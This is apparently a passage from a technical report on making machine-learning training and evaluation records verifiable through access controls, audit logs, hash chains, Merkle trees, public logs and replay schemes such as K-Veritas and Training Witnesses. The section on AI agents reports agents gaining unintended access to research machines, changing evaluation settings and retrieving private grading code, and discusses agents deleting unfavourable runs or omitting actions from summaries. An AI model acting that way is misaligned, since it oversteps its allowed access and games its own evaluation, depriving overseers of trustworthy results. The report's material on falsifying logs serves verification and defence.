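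Neither entry mentions anyone using these flaws to falsify a score. Outsiders rarely have a reason to improve somebody else's results, though a rival might want to damage them. The flaws also help a dishonest trainer, who can answer an accusation by saying that an outsider could have written the false record. Keita and Homan's requirement that authors be unable to deny a record later is therefore hard to meet on a server that outsiders can write to.

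#### AI agents

Teams increasingly let AI agents start runs, read the results and clean up afterwards. The agents work through connectors, which present a tool's API as a list of actions. One connector for MLflow includes an action for deleting runs, which PolicyLayer's *delete_run* rates as a "critical risk". PolicyLayer sells controls on what agents may do, so it has an interest in a high rating. The page also warns that the action has "no undo", although its own description correctly states that MLflow can restore the run. Deletion is still a real risk, because an agent instructed to remove failed runs might delete the unfavourable results that a verifier needs, even if nobody intends to deceive.

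An agent may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI reported that on July 19, 2026, five of its agents built on the work of other agents to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code there, according to the account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

Changed settings are worse for a verifier than a changed score. If an agent edits the evaluation to skip twelve questions, the script does compute 84.0%, and the tracking tool records that number correctly. No one has to alter the record afterwards, and locking it would only preserve the wrong score. Threat models usually cover the trainer, the operator and outsiders, but in this incident the model under test interfered with its own evaluation. A tracking server also needs protection from such an agent if the agent can reach it over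 the network or if the server's password is stored on the same machine as the agent.

#### The owners of the tracking companies

An outside host is useful to a verifier mainly because it has no stake in the result. Two purchases have weakened that argument. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs for AI work, bought W&B in 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI announced it was buying Neptune, another tracking tool, and Neptune told customers it would close its service to them.

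When a W&B customer also rents GPUs from CoreWeave, one company now holds the training record and supplies the machines. CoreWeave could in principle use its billing data to confirm that the GPUs were busy when the log shows training. But a verifier should not count the log and the billing data as independent sources, because the same company keeps both and earns money from the trainer. This is a modest conflict of interest, similar to that of an accounting firm paid by the client it audits.

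OpenAI owns Neptune, so a record of an OpenAI run in Neptune has the same trainer and operator, and it gives an outsider no more assurance than a record on a private server. Other customers had to export their records before the hosted service closed if they wanted to keep them. After the closure, the trainer held the only copy and could edit it.

Databricks and Hugging Face also train their own models, so a verifier should ask the same question about records that either company hosts.

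### Access roles, audit logs and write-once storage

Companies usually respond to these risks in one of three ways, the simplest of which is to limit each user's permissions. MLflow has an optional password system with separate permissions to read, edit and delete, and whoever creates an experiment automatically gets all of them. That suits a laboratory notebook, but it gives the most power to the person with the strongest motive to alter the record. A stricter team could have an administrator create the experiments and let trainers add results but not delete runs. A trainer could still log a second value or change a tag, since MLflow treats both as ordinary edits. The verifier also has to trust the administrator who assigns the roles, the software that enforces them, and everyone who holds a password.

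#### Audit logs

An audit log is a separate record of who changed what and when, so it can expose changes. Databricks has something close to this for its managed MLflow. Databricks' *MLflow system tables reference* describes a table that keeps two times for every metric, the one that the user gave and the one at which the system inserted the value. For the running example, the table might contain:

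| Value | Time the user gave | Time of insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.790 | Monday 10:00 | Monday 10:00 |
| 0.840 | Monday 10:01 | Thursday 16:20 |

The backdated entry is now obvious. A late insertion can be innocent, for instance if a machine was offline, but the team would have to explain why one value arrived immediately and the other arrived three days later. The arrival times would also expose the copied run described earlier, because a whole training curve that supposedly took two days to produce would have arrived within minutes.

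The tables record less about other changes. For each run, Databricks keeps the current tags and status and the time of the last update. A verifier could learn that someone changed the run on Thursday, but not that the tag had previously named a different commit. The tables also record when a user deleted a run, so a verifier could tell that the nineteen missing evaluations had been deleted. The user supplies a run's start and end times, as in ordinary MLflow.

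By default, only account administrators can read the Databricks tables. They can give others access, or build a view that shows only chosen experiments. Such a view lets an outside auditor check those experiments without seeing the company's other work, but an administrator could leave out the experiment that contains the bad runs. Databricks began recording this data in September 2025, and the tables were still in preview when it wrote the reference page.

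A verifier who relies on these tables trusts Databricks to record the times correctly and not change them, and trusts the trainer's administrator to show everything. The verifier can fairly easily trust Databricks, which has little reason to falsify a customer's log, but may find it harder to trust the administrator, who probably works for the trainer.

When a team runs its own server, the operator can edit the audit log along with the record. If the log only covers requests to MLflow, a direct change to the database may not appear in it. Sending each log entry straight to another organisation helps protect against edits to the log, and a hash chain can make later edits detectable.

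#### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service has a "governance" mode, in which users with a special permission can still remove the lock, and a "compliance" mode, in which no user can, not even the account owner. Closing the account destroys the files even in compliance mode. A verifier should therefore ask which mode a team uses and who owns the account.

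The lock also applies only once the file reaches storage. If the team copies its tracking records there at midnight, someone can change the score in the database on Monday afternoon, and the storage will preserve the altered 0.840 as if it were the original. Copying each entry as the script logs it closes most of this gap, but doesn't help if the script sent an invented number or the team never sent the run.

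Locking everything would stop honest teams from correcting their mistakes. MLflow's treatment of metrics is a reasonable compromise, because it adds a correction as a new entry and keeps the old one. A team could handle tags, settings and summaries the same way, showing readers the latest value by default and showing verifiers every value.

Who owns the storage account probably matters more than how strong the lock is. If a conference or regulator owned the account and the trainer could only add files to it, the trainer could not change an entry or close the account. The trainer would still decide which files to send, and the verifier would still have to trust Amazon to enforce the lock, but the verifier would no longer depend on the trainer's administrator or on the company that makes the tracking tool.

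## Tamper evidence: hash chains, timestamps and public logs

Giving a conference or regulator a copy of every entry would expose later changes, but many teams don't want to hand over their training records. A team can get much of the same protection by handing over only a hash and keeping the entries on its own server.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

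h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the entry at position i, and h_{i−1} is the previous hash. The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far and on their order.

As a small example, suppose the team evaluates its model three times and gets 79.0%, 77.5% and 80.5%, which the log stores as 790, 775 and 805. Let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new entry, and take the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 1.

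| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 790 to 840 |
|---|---|---|
| 790 | 821 | 871 |
| 775 | 304 | 857 |
| 805 | 259 | 453 |

If a forger changes only the first entry, the log still has 821 beside it, and a verifier who recomputes the hash gets 871. If the forger replaces 821 as well, the next hash no longer fits, and so on to the end of the chain. (With this toy function, a forger could pick a third entry that brings the last hash back to 259. SHA-256 makes that infeasible.)

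But a trainer who holds the whole chain can instantly replace all three hashes. The new chain ends in 453 and is internally consistent, so a verifier can reject it only by knowing that the chain ended in 259 on Monday.

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) illustrates this with a test on a hash chain over ten successive versions of a model's weights. A simulated attacker changed the third version by 0.01 and rebuilt the chain from there, which changed all eight hashes from that point on, including the last. The test counts this as certain detection, but its verifier already had the original last hash.

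The same condition applies to the training ledger proposed in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026). Its auditor replays the hash chain, recomputes a hash of the dataset, compares the first and last weights with the ones the trainer declared, and checks that the reported metrics agree with the ledger. A trainer who rebuilt the whole ledger consistently would pass. The dataset hash also covers only a list of document identifiers, so unless each identifier is a hash of the document's text, the trainer could change the text without changing the dataset hash.

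### Timestamps from an outside party

To make changes to the end of the chain detectable, the team has to give its latest hash to someone else. It can send the hash to the reviewer, print it in a newspaper, or have a timestamping authority sign it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies how such an authority works. The team sends a hash, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the data, and it must leave the requester's identity out of the token.

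Suppose the team gets a token for 259 at 10:05 on Monday. If somebody goes back on Thursday and alters the first score, the rebuilt chain ends in 453. The team can get a token for 453 too, but it will have Thursday's date, so a verifier who insists on a token from Monday will notice the change.

A dishonest team could still prepare two chains on Monday, one with 79.0% and another with 84.0%, get a token for each, and decide later which to show. The authority would have no reason to object, because it would see only two unrelated hashes. A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but it doesn't rule out other versions.

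### Forward-secure logs

Entries logged after the last timestamp are unprotected until the next one, and a machine that is often offline may go a long time between timestamps. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for such machines, which an intruder might take over before anyone collects the entries. The log uses a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of hash that nobody can compute without a secret key.

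The logging machine starts with a random key, A₀, and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j, it then computes:

Y_j = H(Y_{j−1}, entry_j)

Z_j = MAC of Y_j under the key A_j

A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

The logging machine stores Y_j and Z_j beside the entry and erases A_j. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key A₅₀₁ and can compute later keys from it but not earlier ones, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. If the intruder changes entry 200 and rebuilds the chain, the old MACs no longer match. The trusted machine can detect the mismatch because it can recompute every key from A₀.

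But the trusted machine has to check every MAC. Ma and Tsudik found in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an auditor can miss a change if the machine checks only the latest MAC. After rebuilding the chain, the intruder can use A₅₀₁ to make a valid MAC for a new entry. That MAC passes, and the mismatched MACs on earlier entries go unchecked.

Changing the key less often saves computation but weakens the protection. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues) notes that if a logger changes its key once per batch of entries, an intruder who gets the current key can forge every entry in that batch. The CUSTOS logger keeps its key in protected hardware.

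Forward-secure logging would help a lab if an intruder or an AI agent gained unauthorized access to its tracking server. It does little against a dishonest trainer, who sets up the machine and can keep a copy of A₀. Kelsey himself warned in an email, reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

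Schneier and Kelsey also describe a defence that does constrain a machine's owner. Two logging machines regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs. If two rival labs did this every hour, neither could rewrite Monday's entries without contradicting the other's log.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that a single entry belongs to a chain, the operator has to supply something for every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until a single hash, the root, covers everything. The tree below has seven entries and follows an example by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification also known as RFC 9162:

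```
                 root
             /          \
           k              l
         /   \          /   \
       g       h       i     j
      / \     / \     / \    |
     a   b   c   d   e   f   |
     |   |   |   |   |   |   |
     1   2   3   4   5   6   7
```

The letters are hashes. Hashing entry 4 gives d, hashing c and d together gives h, and so on upwards.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 4, the operator sends hashes c, g and l. The verifier hashes the entry to get d, then combines d with c to get h, h with g to get k, and k with l. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log.

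An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In a hash chain of the same length, the proof for a randomly chosen entry would take about 524,000 hashes on average, or nearly 17 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a working log of 80 million entries using a tree. Their proofs were about 3 kilobytes, compared with an estimated 800 megabytes for a chain.

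A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of a log. When the log above had four entries, its root was k. A verifier who kept k needs only l from the operator, because hashing k and l together must give the current root. If someone had changed one of the first four entries, the current tree would have a different hash in place of k, and the operator could not find an l that would produce the current root when hashed with k. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

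Verifiers need both inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. An operator could build a new tree every night with a few scores altered, and each tree would produce valid inclusion proofs for its own entries. Only a consistency proof shows that tonight's tree preserves the entries in last night's. Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to request this proof, because an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can alter the entries it covers. Their design assumes at least one honest auditor.

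Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets a log's operator prove that a search has returned every match. Each node stores a summary of the entries below it, such as whether any of them is flagged. If all twenty evaluations of a given model were flagged in the log, the operator could return them and prove that the tree contains no other flagged entries. This would prevent someone from hiding a flagged evaluation after logging it, but would not reveal one that the team never logged or logged without the flag.

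### Public logs

A transparency log is a public, append-only list built on a Merkle tree. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces Certificate Transparency to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates, and proposes a similar log for signatures on released models.

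Laurie and colleagues' rules let anyone submit a certificate that traces back to an issuer the log accepts. The log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time but doesn't check whether the certificate is legitimate. Website owners watch the log for certificates they never requested, and browsers can refuse a certificate that comes without the signed promise.

Laurie and colleagues say that the mechanism would work for any kind of data. The cryptography would be easy to apply to training records, but people would need to be given a reason to check them. A website owner has an obvious reason to look for forged certificates, whereas few people would read a list of someone else's evaluations. Competitors might read it, as might a conference that accepted only results logged in advance.

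A public log could also expose the team that prepared two versions of its record on Monday, but only if each entry openly names the trainer, the model and the benchmark. If the entries are bare hashes, a reader can't tell two versions of one score from two unrelated runs. The team could hash the rest of each entry, but it should hash the score together with a random number. A benchmark of 200 questions has only 201 possible scores, so anyone could otherwise hash them all to find the match.

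### Attacks on the log and the replies to them

#### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, showing the team's internal auditor one with 79.0% and the reviewer one with 84.0%. Both trees grow properly and pass every check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that readers must therefore treat the log as a trusted third party. Readers can address this by comparing the signed roots they have received, a practice known as gossip, but the specification doesn't define how. If two readers find different roots for the same number of entries, the operator's signatures prove that it cheated.

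Witnesses make this comparison routine. In a witnessed log, several outside organisations each ask for a consistency proof and countersign the new root if it follows from the last one they signed. They see only hashes, not the training run. If there are five witnesses and readers require three countersignatures, two conflicting roots would need six, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If readers require four, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

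#### A log with its end cut off

The beginning of a valid hash chain is also a valid hash chain. If the team logs twenty evaluations and the seventh scores 84.0%, it can delete the later entries and claim it ran only seven. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. They showed that Schneier and Kelsey's log is vulnerable to it until the log is closed, because the trusted machine has no record of how many entries there should be.

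To stop a forger from cutting entries off the end of a log, Ma and Tsudik use signatures that combine into one. The logger merges each new signature into the combined one and erases the original, so a forger who cuts a log from twenty entries to seven can't remove the last thirteen signatures. Paccagnella and colleagues object that checking the combined signature requires the entire log. A machine with a network connection can more simply publish the number of entries with each root. A verifier who has seen a root for twenty entries will then reject a log of seven.

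#### Late entry

A timestamp shows that a record existed by a given time, but not how long before then it was created. A team can therefore finish an evaluation and look at the score before deciding whether to log it.

The team can log the start of each run before there is a score, so that a start with no result needs an explanation. If the entry includes the log's latest root hash, which nobody could have predicted, the team must have written the entry after that hash appeared. As with preregistration, the team could still run the evaluation privately before logging its start.

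A commitment made during training is harder to get around if the verifier follows it with an unpredictable check. In the scheme that Nguyen and colleagues propose, the trainer puts a Merkle root of its saved weights on a ledger after every pass through the data. The verifier then recomputes stretches of training selected by a value that doesn't exist until afterwards, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The trainer can't prepare only those stretches, because nobody knows which they are until the root is fixed.

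#### A stolen signing key

Someone who steals a log's key can sign a false root, but honest witnesses will refuse to countersign it if it contradicts earlier ones. Theft of a timestamping authority's key does more damage, because the thief can produce tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, even the genuine ones. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities, or having the authority keep a list of every token it issues.

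A trainer might also falsely claim that its signing key was stolen, to disown an embarrassing result it had signed. A timestamp can show that the signature was made before the trainer reported the theft. The trainer can still claim that a thief signed the result before anyone noticed the key was stolen, so a verifier should set a deadline for reporting thefts.

### Anchoring in a blockchain

Anchoring means writing a hash to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and keep in agreement. FG-Trac, a system described in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), gathers the log entries of a machine learning pipeline into a Merkle tree and puts only the root on a blockchain. The on-chain record for each batch stays the same size however many entries it covers, and the log itself is stored elsewhere. A changed entry is exposed only when somebody recomputes the root,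 although the paper claims that exposure is immediate.

Compared with a witnessed log, a large public blockchain mainly removes the need to choose witnesses. To show different readers different histories, an operator would have to deceive the whole network or compromise a reader's connection to it, which is usually harder than corrupting a few named organisations. The hash also stays on the blockchain if the log's operator goes out of business.

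Anchoring a log's root hash in a blockchain involves fees and delays, and many readers will look up the hash through a company's website, which they then have to trust. The blockchain doesn't preserve the log entries, so if the team loses its log, nobody can recover the score from the root hash. A team can also anchor two versions of a record from two accounts, just as it can get two timestamps. A conference that can persuade five universities to act as witnesses would gain little from a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense for parties who can't agree on anyone to trust, such as companies in rival countries.

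### Entries that were false from the start

If an entry passes a check against a root published at 10:05 and countersigned by honest witnesses, the verifier knows that the entry existed by 10:05 and has not changed since. The check does not show what happened earlier, so an invented score passes as easily as a real one. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge this limit, noting that a malicious client "could insert garbage".

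As with write-once storage, committing sooner leaves less time to alter a genuine result, but it doesn't help against a script that sends a false one. To detect a false result, the verifier needs evidence from the run itself, provided by either an observer such as Keita and Homan's K-Veritas or hardware that attests to the program.

### Commitments in a tracking tool

A tracking server could add commitments without changing how researchers log their results:

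1. When a value arrives, the server writes an entry with the run identifier, the metric, the value, the step, the time the script gave and the time of arrival.
2. It adds the entry to a Merkle tree and sends the script a signed receipt.
3. Every minute, it sends the new root and the number of entries to outside witnesses.
4. When someone edits a tag, changes a summary or deletes a run, the server adds an entry describing the change and leaves the old entries in place.
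5. A verifier who asks about a run gets its entries with their inclusion proofs.

Tamper-evident logging should be fast enough for machine learning experiments. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on one processor core in 2009. A script that logs 50 metrics every ten seconds produces five entries per second, so the prototype could have served 350 such scripts at once.

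Third-party add-ons for MLflow already provide some tamper evidence. Falsify, for example, tags each run with the hash of a claim that was written beforehand and specifies the metric, threshold, dataset and seed. Users can overwrite these tags, so a verifier would want a timestamped copy of the hash from another source.

After logging its results, a training script calls the *ar.io MLflow plugin*, which is still in alpha. The plugin writes a copy of the run's record to MLflow, signs a hash of it, and sends about 500 bytes, including the hash, to Arweave, a blockchain-based storage network. To check the run later, a verifier compares the hash on Arweave with the saved copy, and the saved copy with the parameters, metrics and file hashes that MLflow currently returns. If the script logged 0.790 and someone later changed it to 0.840, the comparison fails, even if they made the change directly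 in the database.

The trainer still has a good deal of control. The guide *Training Provenance* shows that the call is a line in the trainer's own script, so the trainer can leave it out for runs that go badly. By default, the plugin generates its signing key on the machine where the script runs. If the upload to Arweave fails, the run still succeeds, and the record has a signature but no outside copy. A trainer could also copy a run into a new one with a better score, anchor the copy, and delete the original. The Arweave record would then be dated later than the claimed training, but a verifier would notice this only by comparing the two dates.

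Moving the commitment from the script to the server would close some of these gaps, because the trainer could no longer choose which of the logged runs to anchor. A hosting company such as W&B is well placed to do this because it receives values from many competing teams and could cover them all with one published root. Its customers could also check that the company itself had not changed their records.

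## Independent witnesses: observing or replaying a run

A tracking server that commits to every value on arrival will still accept an invented value, such as 0.840. To rule this out, a verifier needs evidence that a real computation produced the number. Without special hardware, that evidence can come from a program that records the run as it happens, someone who repeats part of the run, or a mathematical proof of the run.

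### K-Veritas, an observer program

Keita and Homan built K-Veritas to show that their proposal is workable. A researcher types `kveritas run` before the usual command and changes no code. While the script runs, K-Veritas copies everything it prints, extracts the metrics from that text, and samples processor, memory, GPU and disk usage. It also hashes the source files before and after the run.

At the end, K-Veritas combines all of this into a single 64-character SHA-256 hash and sends only the hash to a signing service. The service signs it with a private key that the author never holds. The author receives a signed report and an archive of the source files, and anyone can check the signature with the service's public key. The data, code and scores never reach the service, so researchers with confidential data can use it.

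K-Veritas also contacts the service whenever a run ends, including when it fails or the researcher interrupts it. If the team did all twenty evaluations under K-Veritas and kept one, the report would show both how many they ran and how many they kept. Runs outside K-Veritas aren't counted, and a researcher might avoid the message by disconnecting the machine before a disappointing run finishes, which would be harder if K-Veritas sent a message at the start.

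Keita and Homan published this record in October 2026:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | Train a Llama 2 model with 15 million weights on TinyStories, a set of short stories |
| Duration | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Loss at step 14,000 | 1.1897 in training, 1.1907 in validation |
| Runs | 1 kept, 0 failed, 0 interrupted |
| Processor time | 8,580 seconds |
| Peak use | 8.46 GB of memory, 99% of the GPU |
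| Hardware samples | 7,200 |
| Source files | 66 tracked, none changed |

A verifier can check such figures against each other. The run lasted about 8,580 seconds, so the script kept roughly one processor core busy throughout, which is plausible for a program that mostly feeds a GPU. The sample count fits the run's length less well. Keita and Homan give a rate of one sample per second, which would produce about 8,580 samples. Another of their records has 3,136 samples for a run of 5 minutes 15 seconds, or about ten per second. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a cap on the number of samples, but a reviewer could reasonably ask about the discrepancy.

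K-Veritas can also produce a valid signature for a run with no visible computation. One record of a 1.8-second evaluation shows 0.0 seconds of processor time, no memory use and an idle GPU. K-Veritas marked it as having too few hardware readings to judge, and Keita and Homan present it as an example of a record that discloses its limits. But a script that scores 200 saved answers would also finish almost instantly, and its hardware readings would look the same as those of a script that just prints 0.840. A verifier should therefore also ask for a record of the model producing the answers.

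### The six requirements and the formal claim

Keita and Homan want other people to build compatible tools, so they define experiment nonrepudiation by six requirements for any such protocol:

- Passivity: the observer does not change the computation.
- Data blindness: the observer never accesses the dataset. (K-Veritas does record hashes of data files, so in practice the data only stay on the author's machine.)
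- Execution binding: the record links the reported numbers to the run that produced them, and the hardware activity fits the claim.
- Tamper evidence: changing any field, even one character of the printed output, invalidates the signature.
- Author-key separation: an independent service holds the signing key.
- Independent verifiability: anyone can check the record without trusting the author.

They also state the guarantee formally. Let R be the observer's record of the run, and let the service's signature be σ = Sign(Hash(R)). For an attacker who presents some record R\* with a signature σ\*, they require that

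Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash.

Here ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature, and ε_hash is the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. Keita and Homan conclude that a false record can pass only if someone breaks the signature scheme or the hash function.

That conclusion depends on the service having signed the hash of the true record. The observer runs on the author's machine, and the service receives only a hash. Suppose the true record contains 0.790. The team changes its copy to 0.840, computes the new hash and sends that to the service. The service cannot distinguish this hash from the hash of the true record, so it signs it. The false record then passes verification, although nobody has forged a signature or found a hash collision.

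To do this, the team would have to modify K-Veritas or write its own program that sends hashes in the same format. A competent programmer could do this because the protocol is open. If a trainer is willing to do it, the signature proves little more than a timestamp would.

Keita and Homan limit their claim to attackers that the protocol covers, and they list several that it does not:

- A modified operating system can feed false readings to the observer.
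- Firmware or a virtual machine can misreport the hardware.
- A thief who steals the service's key can sign anything.
- A script can do heavy computation and print numbers that the author chose.

They plan to add hardware attestation to deal with the first two. They reply to critics that K-Veritas makes fraud harder, because an author who could otherwise commit it with only a text editor must do real computation or compromise the core of the operating system.

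A modified observer requires neither, so this reply overstates the difficulty. The team with the 79.0% model has also already done the real computation, and could add five points before the script prints the score. K-Veritas makes that riskier, because the sealed archive would contain the line of code that adds the points. The team might hide the line in a file that K-Veritas doesn't track, since the TinyStories run read 128 files and K-Veritas tracked 66. But a hidden line is much harder to pass off as a mistake than a wrong number in a table. This deterrent probably justifies the small effort of using the tool, as long as reviewers don't treat the signature as proof.

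K-Veritas can also record AI agents. Before an agent calls a tool, writes a file or starts another agent, a hook adds an entry to a hash chain, and the service signs the end of the chain. If starting an evaluation is one of the recorded actions, an agent that runs a thousand evaluations and reports only the best will leave a thousand entries. The hook protects against an agent that omits actions from its summary, but an agent that took control of the machine could bypass it.

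An observer outside the trainer's machine would be harder to fool. The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that copy the traffic between machines in a data centre. Inspectors would pick random samples from records that the trainer had committed to earlier, and rerun the sampled computations on machines with no outside connection. This method suits large training runs, in which many machines constantly exchange data, but it would reveal little about a small run on one computer.

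### Replaying logged steps

Training consists of many small updates to the weights. A verifier who has the data, the settings and the weights from before an update can repeat the update and compare the result. Hengrui Jia and colleagues turned this into a protocol in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer keeps copies of the weights from different points in training, along with the settings, a record of which data led to each copy, and signatures of those data.

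Let θᵢ be one saved copy, xᵢ the data used next, and g the update rule. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), the log is valid if every step satisfies

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and ε is a tolerance.

The protocol needs a tolerance because GPUs often give slightly different results for the same calculation. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the order can change how the sum is rounded. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Small rounding differences accumulate over thousands of updates.

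A trainer can force a fixed order, but this slows training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) put the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. The slowdown is worse for models so large that each layer is split across several GPUs, where the available settings for a fixed order reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Saved weights also take up a lot of storage. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-weight model takes about 810 GB, so saving a copy at each of 100 steps takes 81 TB.

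The tolerance also lets someone who has the final weights try to forge a training history in which each step is close enough to pass. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes two later attacks that generate false proofs with little computation. One comes from Fang and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). A full repair would depend on a better understanding of how optimization works.

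In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, a check that takes less computation. A language model temporarily overfits to the text it has just seen, so a saved copy should do unusually well on the data the trainer says came just before it. Liu and Sharma point out that this can confirm the declared data but can't rule out additions. A team could declare all its other training data and secretly train on the 200 benchmark questions as well.

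### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's own system, Training Witnesses (September 2026), replays randomly chosen steps during training, on the trainer's machine. This avoids storing or sending a long series of weights. A companion program does the following at each update:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the batch of data, and the optimizer state (the running values that many training methods keep between updates).
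2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It derives a random number from these fingerprints, which decides whether to replay the update. In the main tests it replayed 1% of updates.
4. For a replay, it repeats the update with a sealed copy of the declared training code and compares the results.

As with the unpredictable checks described earlier, the trainer can't know in advance which updates won't be replayed. The program signs each entry and adds it to a hash chain. It also measures the size of the sealed code, so that nobody can hide a dataset in it.

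#### Sketches of the weights

The program has to fingerprint the weights at every update, so it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower one and hashes the result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. Take a row of only two weights, 1 and 2, and a sketch that multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the products:

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

If someone changes the first weight to 5, the sketch becomes 4.6, which reveals the change. To hide it, they must also change the second weight to −1, which brings the sketch back to 2.2. In general, a sketch that keeps l numbers per row exposes any change to l or fewer weights in that row. A hidden change must therefore affect more than l weights in a row, which makes it easier to find by checking weights at random.

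The sketch's multipliers are public, so Liu and Sharma tested an attacker who knows them. The attacker adjusted a model with 100 million weights to change its behaviour on chosen text while keeping the sketch as close as possible to the original. The sketch still exposed every altered model in the published results.

#### What the record certifies

The program records a secure hash of each batch of data and a second set of hashes covering every passage of a fixed length. A verifier can hash a benchmark question and search for a match among the passage hashes. This only finds exact copies, so it would miss a reworded question.

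If the trainer publishes the model's weights, a verifier can confirm that the test questions were not in the training data. If the trainer also publishes the training data, the verifier can confirm which data went into the model. Liu and Sharma do not offer either check for a model that is available only through an online service.

In the running example, the record could support a claim that the model never trained on the 200 questions. It would not certify the score, because Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard does not verify how a trainer scores the answers. This limitation is less serious when a verifier has the weights, because they can run the benchmark themselves and get about 79%. If the trainer fine-tunes an existing model, that model could also have been trained on undeclared data, which the system does not check.

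For a model with 2.02 billion weights trained on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

### How many false steps escape

Suppose that the program replays each step with probability p and that a replay always exposes a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ.

| False steps | All escape if p = 1% | All escape if p = 10% |
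|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 5% | almost never |

If the program replays a random 1% of the steps, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps. To have the same chance of catching a single false step, it would have to replay 95% of the run.

In the formula, the chance of detection depends on how many steps use undeclared data, so a team is less likely to be caught if it concentrates that data in fewer steps. If the team adds one of the 200 benchmark questions to each of 200 steps, it escapes detection 13% of the time. If it puts all 200 in one large batch and trains on that batch ten times, it escapes 90% of the time. Ten updates may or may not be enough to raise the score by five points. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of inserted text, but they tested only insertions spread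 evenly over the run.

Their formal guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests. If a false change leaves the sketch unaltered, the replay may depend on a check of one randomly chosen weight. The guaranteed limit on a single step's chance of escape is then

1 − p × G/N,

where N is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number that a hidden change must affect. With 2 billion weights, G = 21 and p = 1%, the chance of catching such a step could be as low as one in ten billion. Training on undeclared text changes a huge number of weights and would almost certainly alter the sketch, so (1 − p)ᵏ is a fair estimate for that kind of cheating, and it agrees with the tests. The weak guarantee matters more for a trainer who edits a few weights deliberately.

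A trainer with a 5% chance of escaping detection could also keep restarting, and would succeed after twenty attempts on average. Liu and Sharma prevent this by having the verifier register each attempt and treat abandoned ones as failures. Their defence depends on someone counting the attempts, as with the missing runs discussed earlier.

### The program that the trainer must not break

The companion program, which holds the signing keys and does the replays, runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma protect it with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its owner can run it but should not be able to extract its secrets. They assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, copy its code out or modify it without spoiling the record. If that assumption fails, the trainer can sign an entirely made-up training history, and the calculations above no longer apply.

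K-Veritas has a similar weakness, though Training Witnesses is more resistant. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false record. The agent tried for eight hours and failed. Liu and Sharma did not commission a professional security audit, and they do not claim that the protection is complete. One agent's failure over eight hours is weak evidence, since a company with a valuable model to promote could spend months trying.

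The formal proofs assume a more secure setup, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. Liu and Sharma used the scrambled program because it is faster, so the factor of 1.19 applies to the less secure version.

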